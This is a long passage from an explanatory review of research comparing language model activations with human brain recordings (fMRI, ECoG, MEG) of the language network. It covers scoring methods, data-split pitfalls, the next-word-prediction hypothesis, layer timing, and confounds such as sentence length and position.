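Contiguous splits also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues cut their podcast into ten consecutive segments, so the test segment came from the same story as the training data. Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages but kept other passages on the same topics for training. AlKhamissi and colleagues held out entire topics, which halved the raw scores of trained models compared with a random split. Holding out topics is the strictest of these tests, but a model can fail it just because the regression was trained on too little relevant text. Kriegeskorte and Douglas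 argue that a result supports conclusions only at the level of generalisation the researchers tested, so a regression that works on new sentences about accordions may not work on new topics.

### Measures that compare similarities

Some studies use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which doesn't require fitting weights. Researchers measure how much the responses to each pair of sentences differ, both in the model and in the brain. "Ana has seven apples" and "Ben has three apples" might produce similar patterns in both systems, while "The dots bounced apart" might produce a different one. The 384 sentences in the Pereira experiment form 73,536 pairs, and the RSA score is the correlation between the model's differences and the brain's across those pairs. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used RSA to compare 23 language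 models with fMRI recordings.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't match individual units to voxels, and it can't give more weight to the relevant activations. If 50 activations match a brain area and 1,550 vary for other reasons, the differences RSA measures between sentences will mostly reflect the 1,550, whereas a regression could pick out the 50.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is closely related. Researchers subtract the average from each activation and each voxel, then compute the similarity of every pair of sentences as a product of their response patterns. If K holds the similarities in the model and L those in the brain, the most common version is

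CKA = ΣKL / √(ΣK² × ΣL²)

where each sum runs over all pairs, including each sentence with itself. The score doesn't change if one rotates either system's patterns or scales them all up. Patterns with a lot of variance dominate it, so it can miss a subtle but important distinction, such as singular versus plural.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested all three measures by giving a trained model random tokens in place of the text that the participants had read. A useful measure should give a much lower score for random tokens. CKA gave similar scores for random tokens and real text, and gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones. Regression separated real from random text more clearly than RSA did. This is a good reason to prefer regression on these datasets, but regression ignores everything in the model that doesn't help to predict the voxel, whereas RSA and CKA give a lower score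 when a model contains a lot of information that the brain area lacks.

### Inferences from a high score

A high score on properly separated test text shows that the activations contain information linearly related to the brain signal, but not what that information is. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give an example from vision, where retinal activity can be used to distinguish a particular picture of a cat from a particular picture of a dog, long before the brain has recognized either animal. A voxel could likewise respond to sentence length, which a model's activations also reflect. They conclude that researchers can learn little about theory from one successful model and need to compare many models, including simple ones.

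The score also doesn't show that the model uses the information it shares with the brain. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as the main criticism of methods that read information out of a system, since that information may not affect what the system does. Intervening on the model provides better evidence. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling the same text well. These models got worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving syntax and meaning. This suggests that models need some of the information they share with the brain, although such training can also change other things in a model.

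A model can share information with the brain without computing it in the same way or for the same purpose. Some researchers have argued that the brain must constantly predict the next word, because models that do this well also predict brain activity well. Antonello and Huth found the same relationship across 97 sets of linguistic features, with a correlation of 0.847. But the features that best predicted brain activity also transferred best to a model for translating English into German, which English speakers presumably don't do when they listen to podcasts. Antonello and Huth suggest that next-word prediction is one of many tasks that teach a model generally useful features of language. They accept that the brain may predict words, but don't think results from encoding models prove it.

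Finally, a high score in the language network reveals little about the rest of the model. Suppose one group of units tracks the grammar of the story about Ana's apples and another works out the sum. If the grammar units predict the language network well, the regression can give the arithmetic units almost no weight, and the score would be nearly the same without them. To find out whether the arithmetic units resemble anything in the brain, researchers would need recordings from areas that respond to arithmetic.

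## What fMRI and ECoG comparisons found in the language network

By 2020 several groups had found that language models' activations predict brain responses to text, but most had tested only a few models on one dataset. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models on three datasets to find which kinds best match the language network. The simplest models, such as GloVe, give each word the same vector in every context. Others were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary, and many were transformers.

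The researchers used a localizer to find each participant's language areas, fitted a regression to 80% of the material and tested it on the other 20%. They reported the score of each model's best layer as a percentage of the noise ceiling. GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer transformer, did best across the three datasets.

| Recording | Participants | Material | Noise ceiling (r) | GPT-2 XL's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
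| fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences from short passages, read one sentence at a time | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| ECoG | 5 | 52 eight-word sentences, read one word at a time | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| fMRI | 5 | spoken stories of about five minutes each | 0.20 | 32% |

Earlier models had typically reached 30 to 50% of the ceiling. But the ceilings are so low that even a score of 100% means explaining only about 10% of the raw variance in the first dataset and 3% in the second. For the stories, GPT-2 XL's predictions correlated with the recordings at only about 0.06. The first dataset is the Pereira dataset, on which shuffled splits can inflate scores. The score of 100% is therefore weak evidence of a complete match.

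In this study, models that were better at predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles had higher brain scores. The correlation was 0.44 averaged across the datasets, although it was not significant for the ECoG data alone. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. Models with high brain scores were also better at predicting how long about 180 people took to read each word of a set of stories. Untrained models with random weights also scored well above chance, so learning to predict words cannot be the only source of the match.

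The 43 models differed in size, design and training data, which makes it hard to tell which difference mattered. Caucheteux and King reduced this problem in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022) by training 36 small transformers on the same Wikipedia text. They used recordings of 102 people reading 400 unconnected Dutch sentences, once in an fMRI scanner and once during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons with sensors outside the head. Like ECoG, MEG follows activity over milliseconds, but it locates that activity less precisely.

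In every transformer, the middle layers predicted the recordings best. Their fMRI brain scores were 0.031 higher than the input layer's and 0.011 higher than the output layer's, which are large differences relative to the noise ceiling of 0.060. A model's accuracy at predicting words mattered more than its size, design or length of training, and correlated with brain scores at 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG. But among models that predict a word from the text before it, fMRI scores peaked in those that guessed 32% of words correctly and MEG scores in those that guessed 43%. Models that reached 46% scored significantly lower on both.

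*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the brain anticipates a word before it arrives, which neither of the studies above did. It used ECoG recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers first asked 50 other people to guess each of the podcast's 5,113 words from the ten words before it. On average they guessed 28% correctly, whereas always guessing "the" would have given 6%. How predictable each word was for these people correlated strongly with how predictable it was for GPT-2 (r = 0.79).

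The patients only listened and were not asked to guess anything. For each word, the researchers used its GloVe vector to predict activity at 160 electrodes, from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. The predictions were most accurate 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but they were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before it. When GPT-2's top prediction was wrong, activity before the word matched the predicted word, and activity afterwards matched the word the patients heard. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was also higher if GPT-2 had given the word a low probability.

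Goldstein and colleagues then replaced the GloVe vectors with GPT-2's activations, which depend on context. For example, the word "monkey" occurs many times in the podcast, and GPT-2 gives it a different vector each time. These activations predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where the GloVe vectors could not. Swapping the GPT-2 vectors between occurrences of the same word made the predictions much worse, so the brain's response to a word also depends on its context.

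### The shared-prediction hypothesis

Together, these studies suggest that models and the language network may match because both are optimised for prediction. Developers train language models to predict the next word, and models that do this well tend to match the brain well. The brain also seems to anticipate words. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the human language system is optimised for prediction because prediction helps it extract meaning efficiently. This applies an older theory, predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* argues for the theory using fMRI recordings from 304 people who listened to stories.

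Antonello and Huth object that this reasoning is backwards. If the brain predicts words, a model that also predicts words should match it better than one that doesn't, other things being equal. But a good match doesn't show that the brain predicts words, because the model has many other properties that could explain it. They suggest instead that the match comes from generally useful features of language, which a model can learn by predicting words.

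To measure how useful features are in general, they tested how well each of their 97 sets of linguistic features could predict the other 96. The results correlated with brain scores at 0.864, about as strongly as next-word prediction did. Correlations across models therefore cannot show whether prediction or general usefulness explains the brain scores. A model can have widely useful features and still do poorly on a handful of specific tests, so the finding that other language tasks did not track brain scores does not necessarily favour prediction.

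Comparing the layers of one model is a more direct test. A model's later layers are better at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, the last layer should explain something about brain activity that earlier layers don't. Antonello and Huth tested this with the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. The ninth layer had the highest brain score. Adding the twelfth layer to the regression did not explain significantly more variance anywhere in the cortex, even though that layer predicted words better. The middle-layer advantage in the Dutch data is consistent with this result. Antonello and Huth accept that the brain might predict concepts rather than words, or that fMRI might be too coarse to detect its predictions, but they want supporters of the theory to say what evidence would count against it.

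A regression can use a word's vector to predict brain activity from before the word begins, even if the brain did not anticipate the word, because neighbouring words in a text are related. If the current word is "apples", the previous one is more likely to have been "seven" than "sighs", so the regression can use the vector for "apples" to predict the brain's response to "seven".

*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such relationships are enough to produce the effect. The researchers first reproduced it in MEG recordings from three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. A word's vector predicted brain activity before the word began, and did so better when the word was predictable. They then ran the same analysis on the fixed vectors of the preceding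 words and on the sound of the speech, neither of which can predict anything. Both effects appeared in each, and did so again when the researchers used the podcast from the ECoG study.

Goldstein and colleagues had checked for this problem by removing pairs of words that occurred more than once and, separately, by removing the previous word's information from each vector. Schönmann and colleagues applied similar checks, one of them more general, to the sound of the speech, and the effect persisted. Removing information from the vectors leaves the relationships between words in the speech itself, so the regression can learn them again. GPT-2's wrong guesses seem open to the same objection, because GPT-2 derives each guess from the preceding words, so the guess carries information about them.

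The brain may still predict words. People read predictable words faster, and brain responses after a word begins are stronger when the word is surprising. But a surprising word may also be harder to fit into the sentence, which could explain the stronger response even if the brain made no prediction beforehand.

Schönmann and colleagues suggest two ways to separate the explanations. Researchers could check whether a word's vector predicts earlier brain activity better than the relationships in the text alone would allow. It did not in the MEG data, but it might in ECoG data, which are less noisy. Researchers could also select passages in which the preceding words do not help the regression. Antonello and Huth would consider it strong evidence to find a neural circuit that encodes prediction as a goal of language learning, which is much harder to do. For now, results from encoding models support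 the claim that language models and the language network share useful features of language, but not the stronger claim that they share a goal.

### Using a model to raise and lower brain activity

In all of these studies, the researchers predicted responses to texts chosen without the model's help. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used a model to find sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses, then tested those sentences on new people.

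Five participants first read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers averaged the response to each sentence across the left-hemisphere language network and the five participants, then fitted a ridge regression to predict this average from the activations in layer 22 of GPT-2 XL. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the measured responses at r = 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56. The researchers then applied the regression to about 1.8 million sentences from large collections of text. They selected 250 "drive" sentences with very high predicted responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and 250 "suppress" sentences with very low ones, such as "We were sitting on the couch".

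Three new participants read the drive and suppress sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Their response was 85.7% higher to the drive sentences than to the original ones, and 97.5% lower to the suppress sentences. Four more people read the sentences in blocks of one kind, a more traditional design. Their response was only 12.9% higher to the drive sentences and 56.6% lower to the suppress sentences. The size of the effects therefore depends a lot on the scanning method, and the two tests included only seven people.

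The regression also predicted differences between individual sentences. Across all 1,500 sentences, its predictions correlated with the new participants' average responses at 0.43. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that variation between people would limit even a perfect model to 0.62. For the 1,000 ordinary sentences alone, the correlation was 0.30, with an estimated limit of 0.39.

This is a harder test than predicting held-out recordings from the same experiment. Both the people and the selected sentences were new, so the regression could not rely on one person's peculiarities or on similarities between neighbouring sentences. Many of the predicted responses also lay well outside the range for the original 1,000 sentences, where a regression that had learned only an accidental pattern in those sentences would probably have failed. The researchers chose the new sentences to change brain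 activity in a stated direction, so a failure would have been obvious.

A second method was less successful. The researchers altered random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response, instead of searching for existing sentences. In two participants, the sentences altered to raise the response increased activity by 57% over the originals, but those altered to lower it failed to do so. Many of the altered sentences resembled lists of words, which were absent from the regression's training data.

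The experiment shows that sentences can be chosen to control how strongly the network responds, but it does not test whether the model represents each sentence as the network does. A few simple properties of sentences may explain much of the effect. The network responded more strongly when GPT-2 XL assigned a sentence a lower probability, with a correlation of −0.30 between log probability and response among the ordinary sentences. It also responded more to sentences that people rated as less grammatical or less plausible. This trend has a limit, because lists of unconnected words produce a weaker response than sentences do. But a model that captured only how unusual a sentence is could have been used to select many of the same drive and suppress sentences.

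Participants in a separate experiment rated how much each sentence made them think about other people's mental states. Among the ordinary sentences, these ratings were almost uncorrelated with the language network's response (r = −0.05), which is consistent with a separation between language and other kinds of thought.

### The order of layers and the timing of brain responses

A transformer processes a word layer by layer, from first to last. If the brain builds up similar information in a similar order, early layers should match early brain responses and later layers should match later ones. That pattern would be some evidence of shared computation, which ordinary brain scores cannot provide.

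The MEG recordings of Dutch readers already hinted at this. Caucheteux and King found that the identity of the word being read improved their predictions of the recordings most at around 400 milliseconds, while adding the word's context helped most about a second after the word appeared. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) tested the order directly with 22 models and MEG recordings from three people who listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They predicted each model's activations from the brain recordings, the reverse of the usual regression. For each of nine layers in a model, they found when the match peaked, then correlated that time with the layer's depth.

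Averaged over nine of the models, the correlation between layer order and the timing of brain responses was 0.99. It was lowest for GPT-2 XL, the oldest of the nine, at 0.85. Two models that were not standard transformers showed the same order, so the result doesn't depend on the transformer design. Untrained models did not show this order. Models that read text in both directions matched the brain about as well overall, but their layers followed the timing of brain responses much less closely than those of models that read in one direction, as people hear speech.

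Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, found the same order with ECoG. Nine patients listened to a 30-minute podcast, and the researchers analysed words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly. In three areas that process language, a layer's depth correlated with the time at which it best matched brain activity. The correlation was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, 0.92 in the front part of the superior temporal gyrus, and 0.93 at the tip of the temporal lobe, though the last figure comes from only six electrodes. Deeper layers did not match later activity in an area close to the auditory cortex that mainly processes sound.

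The middle layers again scored highest, with layer 22 of 48 the best match in the inferior frontal gyrus. But Goldstein and colleagues found that early and late layers matched brain activity partly through information missing from layer 22. Antonello and Huth had found no such contribution from the last layer in fMRI. The two results may differ because fMRI blurs together responses that ECoG can separate in time. If so, the fMRI result is weaker evidence than it seemed against the idea that next-word prediction explains the match, although the late layers could also add information unrelated to the next word.

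Prediction does not seem to explain the order itself. Raugel and colleagues divided the words into four groups by how predictable they were to the model Llama 3 8B. Layer depth and timing correlated at 0.92 for the most predictable words and 0.83 for the most surprising, and the layers' timing did not differ significantly between these two groups.

The correlation of 0.99 describes only the order in which the layers' matches to brain activity peak, not how close those matches are. Any system that starts with individual words and gradually combines them with their context might produce a similar order, however it combined them. The findings are good evidence that models and the language areas build up information in a similar order, but they don't show that the brain performs anything like a transformer's 48 separate steps.

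### Model size, context and language

The order also depends on model size. Raugel and colleagues compared eight models from the Pythia family, which differ in size but were trained on the same data. The correlation between depth and timing was 0.44 and not significant in the smallest model, which has 14 million weights. It levelled off among the larger models and reached 0.96 in the largest, which has 12 billion. The overall match with the brain followed a similar trend. The researchers had reduced every layer's activations to 50 numbers, so the larger models did not score higher just because they had more activations to compare.

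Hong and colleagues also found that larger models matched ECoG recordings better. But *From Language to Cognition*, which controlled for the number of predictors, found that model size did not reliably predict the match with the language network. None of this work shows how well the strongest current models, which have far more than 12 billion weights, match the language network, or whether training a model to reason changes the match.

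Longer context has a similar effect to larger model size. With no preceding words, the layers of Llama 3.2 3B showed no significant order in time (r = 0.19). With 1,000 words of context, the correlation was 0.93, and most of the increase came within the first 50 words. The match therefore depends on how a model combines a word with its surroundings, as the experiment with the swapped "monkey" vectors also suggests.

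The advantage of middle layers appeared in people who read separate Dutch sentences and in people who listened to English stories, with both fMRI and faster recordings. Dutch and English are closely related, so this is only limited evidence that the pattern holds across languages. A language with a very different word order or more complex word forms would be a better test. The two studies of layer order used English speech, and the order in which a listener can combine words may depend on the language.

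### How abstract the meaning is

A model could match the language network because both represent a sentence's particular words or because both represent its meaning. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Modeling the Language Cortex with Form-Independent and Enriched Representations of Sentence Meaning* by changing the form of a sentence while keeping most of its meaning. They used three fMRI datasets of people reading sentences, including the Pereira dataset and the one from the drive and suppress experiment.

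One test used an image generator to make up to 100 pictures of each sentence. Vision models' activations for these pictures were then used, in place of a language model's, to predict the language network's response. A single picture usually predicted the response less well than a language model did. Averaging over many pictures improved the predictions, and some vision models then did better than some language models. This worked even for vision models trained without any text. Pictures of a sentence's main nouns and verbs also did well, but pictures of a whole passage's topic, such as beekeeping, did much worse, so the relevant information is more specific than the topic.

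The researchers also asked a language model to write 70 paraphrases of each sentence. Activations averaged over five or fewer paraphrases predicted the brain's response less well than activations for the original sentence. Averaging over more paraphrases improved the predictions, sometimes beyond those from the original. Another set of paraphrases added details that a reader might take for granted, such as maple syrup in a sentence about eating a pancake. These predicted the response better than the original sentence, although the participants had never read the added details.

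Saha and colleagues conclude that the language network represents meaning in a highly abstract form, and more richly than language models do. The first claim has better support than the second. Pictures share no grammar or wording with a sentence, so their success is hard to explain by form alone. But the image generator worked from the sentence and may have added typical details suggested by its words. The enriched paraphrases may help because they give the model more context for a short sentence, rather than because the brain represents added details such as maple syrup. Words that often occur together could produce the same benefit.

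The finding makes formal and functional competence harder to separate, because knowing what usually goes with pancakes is partly knowledge of the world. The language network is still not a reasoning system, since its activity does not change when syllogisms get harder.

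## Other explanations for the match with the language network

A regression can link a model's activations to brain recordings for reasons that have little to do with how either system processes language. For example, both the activations and the recordings may change slowly over time or reflect the number of words in a sentence. In 2024, Feghhi and colleagues looked for explanations of this kind in the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used to compare 43 models. The same team extended the analysis to 45 models in a 2026 paper by Hadidi and colleagues.

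### Closeness in time

The original study split its data at random. To measure how much this contributed to its scores, the team used artificial activations that record only which sentences were close together. Each sentence's activations start as a list with one position for every sentence in the dataset, containing a 1 in that sentence's position and 0 everywhere else. Smoothing then spreads the 1 over neighbouring sentences in the same passage. In a passage of three sentences, the activations at that passage's positions might be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), with zeros at all other positions.

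To measure how much of GPT-2 XL's score these artificial activations account for, the researchers fitted regressions with each set of activations alone and with both together:

share accounted for = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(artificial)) / R²(GPT-2 XL)

Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 10% of the variance alone, the artificial activations explain 12%, and the two together explain 14%. GPT-2 XL adds only 2 points to what the artificial activations explain, so they account for 80% of its score. With random splits, the actual share was over 80% for the Pereira dataset, over 50% for the ECoG recordings and nearly 100% for the spoken stories. Some of this variance may still be linguistic, because neighbouring sentences usually share a topic, but it cannot be separated from slow drifts in the brain signal with these data.

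Random splits also change which layers and models do best. On the Pereira dataset, they gave GPT-2 XL's early and late layers the highest scores, whereas its middle layers did best when the researchers held out whole passages. Three findings of the original study also disappeared with whole passages, sentences or stories held out:

- Transformers that read from left to right no longer consistently beat recurrent networks or transformers that read in both directions.
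- A language model's score on one dataset generally said nothing about its score on another.
- Models that were better at predicting the next word no longer had significantly higher brain scores, unless the comparison included fixed word vectors such as GloVe, which do badly on both.

The last of these weakens the case for shared prediction, but only on these datasets. *Open reviews* (2025), a public review of an early version of the work, points out that Caucheteux and King found the same relationship in about 100 people, and Antonello and Huth found it with five hours of stories per person. Both studies kept their test material properly separate. Hadidi and colleagues agree that the problem is not widespread. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one split its data at random.

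The review also suggests that simple explanations may do unusually well in these voxels. A localizer picks voxels that respond strongly to sentences in general, but an encoding model requires responses that differ from one sentence to the next. Hadidi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

### Sentence length, position and word vectors

Even when whole passages are held out, the match may have a simple explanation. If the brain signal depends on a sentence's length or its position in the passage, a regression can use those features alone to predict some of the signal in a new passage. Feghhi and colleagues therefore started with these two features and then added more complex ones. They first added a fixed vector for each noun, verb, adjective and adverb, then vectors that distinguish word senses, such as the rodent and computer senses of "mouse".

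The most complex feature was sentence structure. The researchers made 100 variants of a sentence by replacing its content words with others of the same grammatical type, then averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over the variants. Averaging removes most of the meaning and keeps what the variants share, which is mainly syntax.

The table shows how much variance each set of features predicted in the Pereira dataset's two experiments, and how little GPT-2 XL added. For each voxel, the researchers kept the best-performing combination of the available features.

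| Features | Variance predicted | With GPT-2 XL added | Share of GPT-2 XL's score accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 1.5% / 3.3% | 3.4% / 4.8% | 39% / 61% |
| + fixed word vectors | 2.9% / 4.8% | 3.6% / 5.3% | 81% / 90% |
| + word senses | 3.2% / 5.1% | 3.8% / 5.5% | 86% / 93% |
| + sentence structure | 3.5% / 5.8% | 3.9% / 5.8% | 90% / 98% |

Unlike length and position, word vectors are an interesting explanation for the match. A vector for "accordion" carries information about what accordions are, so if it helps predict activity in a brain area, that area probably responds to word meaning. According to the table, roughly half of GPT-2 XL's score on this dataset could come from features that carry no information about language, and most of the rest requires only the meanings of separate words, without any processing of context.

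In the ECoG dataset, a word's position in its eight-word sentence accounted for about 82% of GPT-2 XL's score. Position may be a proxy for something linguistic here, because activity at many of these electrodes rises from word to word as people build up the meaning of a sentence. A count of the words would closely track that process. In the spoken stories, GPT-2 XL predicted so little when whole stories were held out that there was hardly any score to explain.

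### Why untrained models score above chance

The activations of a transformer with random weights predict brain responses better than chance, even though the model has learned nothing about language. Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position accounted for 98% of the untrained GPT-2 XL's score in one experiment in the Pereira dataset and 100% in the other. This is a simpler explanation than that of Schrimpf and colleagues, who took the above-chance predictions as a sign that the transformer design itself makes computations more brain-like.

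Sentence position and sentence length both affect the activations even without training. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token that depends only on the token's position in the text. Even if these vectors are random, sentences at the same point in different passages receive similar ones. Length affects the activations through the non-linear function in the feed-forward neurons, which turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. Each token therefore adds a small positive amount on average, so longer sentences get larger totals when researchers sum the activations across tokens.

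*From Language to Cognition* reports a stronger match for untrained models, which reached about half the score of trained models even when whole topics were held out. Trained models given random tokens scored lower than the untrained models, so the scores do depend on the input.

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared several kinds of small untrained network to find out which part of the design matters. Networks that combined information across tokens matched the language network better than those that used only the last token, and even a plain average of the token vectors helped. Within a transformer, combining attention with position vectors worked best. The researchers conclude that combining words with their context makes a network more brain-like even before training. They also found that untrained models did slightly better than chance on tests of grammar, but not on tests of reasoning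 or world knowledge.

This doesn't rule out the simpler reason, because sentences on new topics still differ in length and position, and a network has to combine tokens to represent how many there are. Feghhi and colleagues' explanation would also predict the benefit of position vectors. One of the five datasets in the stricter study consists of separate six-word sentences, where neither length nor position in a passage varies, so untrained models' scores on that dataset alone would be a good test. Until that test is done, a trained model's lead over an untrained one is a safer measure of what the trained model shares with the brain than its full score.

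### Word meaning, syntax and word order

If models and the language network share more than length and position, they could share word meanings, syntax or both. Kauf and colleagues (2024) concluded from the Pereira dataset that lexical-semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor to the similarity between models and the brain. They explained that they split the data at random to expose the regression to a wider range of meanings.

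When Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the question with whole passages held out, length and position accounted for about 55% of the score of GloVe's word vectors. Adding GloVe to these two features significantly improved the predictions in 7.6% of voxels. Length and position accounted for over 80% of the score of the representation of sentence structure, and adding that representation helped in almost no voxels. This fits Kauf and colleagues' conclusion, but Hadidi and colleagues think the Pereira dataset cannot settle the question, because meaning and syntax are both too hard to separate from the simpler features. Saha and colleagues' success with pictures of a sentence's nouns and verbs also suggests that word meanings explain much of the match.

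A model needs information about position to make full use of word order, which is part of syntax. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) set the position vectors of trained models to zero and compared the models' activations with brain recordings of six people from the Pereira dataset. Brain scores fell by up to 0.4, with the largest losses in models that read from left to right. Parra takes this as evidence that the match depends on the structure of language.

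This result has other possible explanations. Removing the position vectors may have also damaged the representation of word meanings, because the models had never processed text without them. Position is also one of the simple features that predict these recordings. Parra doesn't say whether the test held out whole passages. The scores of most left-to-right models peaked in the last layer, similar to the pattern Hadidi and colleagues found with random splits.

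Parra also tested three transformers trained on protein sequences. They scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23, so not every trained transformer matches the brain. But a model whose vocabulary consists mainly of amino acids can barely represent an English sentence, so this is a weak control.

### The language of the training data

A better control is to change only what the model has learned and keep the text and recordings the same, which also holds length, position and closeness in time constant. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) came close to this with fMRI recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. It compared two models of the same size and design, LLaMA-2-7B, trained on roughly 90% English text, and Baichuan2-7B, trained on roughly 55% Chinese text. The table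 gives their scores as a percentage of the noise ceiling, along with those of XLM-R, a smaller model trained on many languages.

| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 85% | 50% | 70% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 59% | 85% | 54% |
| XLM-R | 83% | 82% | 81% |

Each of the first two models matched speakers of its main training language best. The three groups listened in different scanners at different institutions, but that can't explain why the models' ranking reversed between English and Chinese listeners. Tokenization may explain some of LLaMA's low score for Chinese, because Chinese words take more tokens than English ones and the researchers kept only the activations for the last token of each word. It is harder to explain Baichuan's low score for English this way. The result is therefore good evidence that the match depends on what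 a model has learned about a particular language.

The study also found the advantage of middle layers in languages other than Dutch and English. In XLM-R, which has 24 layers, the best match was at layer 15 for English and French and layer 18 for Chinese. Guo and colleagues attribute up to 60% of the difference to the larger number of tokens per Chinese word.

There is also weak evidence of shared syntax. The scores of English-dominant models fell with a language's grammatical distance from English, and they fell 2.3 times as steeply in the inferior frontal gyrus, which the researchers associate with syntax, as in the rear temporal areas, which they associate with word meaning. But there were only three languages, so each slope is based on only three points.

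### A reanalysis in which no model passed

The most sceptical result comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, who reanalysed MEG recordings and two sets of recordings from electrodes inside the skull. Jia required a model to pass four tests:

- Its activations had to predict held-out recordings better than simple features did, and better than the best of a set of controls.
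- Its relationship to different brain areas had to resemble the areas' relationships to one another.
- Removing one kind of information from the activations, such as how predictable a word is, had to reduce the match mainly where the brain signal reflected that information.
- Its match, after subtracting the best control, had to come close enough to the match between brain recordings.

The controls included random numbers that change as slowly as real activations, activations shifted in time, and activations for text with its words scrambled. None of the 146 results passed any of the four tests. An artificial signal that Jia planted in simulated data passed all four, so the method can detect a match when there is one. Repeated recordings in one dataset also passed the test of relationships between areas.

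Although there are 146 results, the evidence is narrow. The MEG dataset accounts for 134 of them, and the largest of the six models has only 1.7 billion weights. In the podcast recordings, even a comparison between two listeners' brains failed Jia's test of relationships, so a model had little chance of passing it.

The controls are also strict enough to remove real similarities. Scrambled text contains the same words as the original, so if a model matches the brain mainly through word meanings, its activations for scrambled text should match the brain nearly as well as those for the original. The model would then fail the test even though the match is linguistic. Jia accepts that the controls can absorb genuine language-related signal.

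A more basic problem is that only 35 of the 414 comparisons with controls had a positive correlation between prediction and recording. Other researchers have predicted ECoG responses to a podcast well above chance, so Jia's analysis may have been poor at finding a match. Jia's results do show that a positive score can easily fail to beat a demanding control, but they are weak evidence that models and the language network share nothing.

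### Which features models and the brain share

Controls can rule out explanations, but they don't identify what the model and the brain have in common. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder to replace a model's activations with features that people can interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. It is trained to rebuild the original vector from the few nonzero features. Many of the features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as descriptions of places.

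The researchers turned the 2,304 activations in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, into about 32,000 features. They also used surprisal as a predictor, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each word, averaged over the sentence. Eight people had listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in an unusually powerful fMRI scanner. For each voxel, one regression selected the most useful features, and a ridge regression then used them to predict the response. In the voxels the researchers examined first, an average of 18 features per voxel predicted responses almost as well as the full set of activations.

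In the voxels that responded most to hard-to-process sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal and the model's features together. But adding the features significantly improved predictions in voxels that responded more strongly to abstract or to concrete sentences. The regressions often selected features for scenery, emotions, questions and possessive pronouns, and the selected features were largely the same in all eight people. Lepori and colleagues also found a group of voxels that responded to content about people, which earlier work had not characterised.

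Within the language network, surprisal alone explained responses in the frontal areas relatively well, while responses in the temporal areas depended more on content. The useful features mostly captured the main differences between texts rather than fine details of the model's activations, so it is less likely that the regression had merely found a few obscure activations that happened to fit.

Two of the features that the regressions often selected track the number of tokens in a sentence, so sentence length contributes here as well, but interpretable features let researchers see that it does. The importance of surprisal also limits what researchers can infer about the model's internals. Surprisal comes from the model's output, so any system that estimated word probabilities equally well would predict those voxels equally well, whatever its internal organisation.

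### The size of the remaining match

On the three datasets from the original study, adding GPT-2 XL to simple features improved predictions little. Hadidi and colleagues added the model's activations to a regression that already included length, position and, for the Pereira dataset, GloVe's word vectors. This significantly improved predictions in about 3.4% of voxels in the Pereira dataset, 4.7% of electrodes in the ECoG dataset, and none of the 60 brain regions recorded during the spoken stories. Three other models gave similar results. These figures may be too low, because a regression with 1,600 activations and a few hundred sentences is likely to overfit, which puts large models at a disadvantage against simple features.

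A linguistic match is more plausible in other datasets. Tuckute and colleagues used separate six-word sentences, so length and position in a passage cannot explain how GPT-2 XL predicted the brain's responses. Its predictions captured nearly half of the explainable variance, although surprisal probably accounts for much of that. Goldstein and colleagues' experiment with the word "monkey" shows that context matters too.

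Even with strict scoring, the size of the match varies so much across datasets that no single percentage can describe how closely models match the language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that SmolLM2-360M, a small model, reached 105% of the noise ceiling on the Pereira dataset and 63% on the six-word sentences, but only 13% and 5% on two sets of spoken stories.

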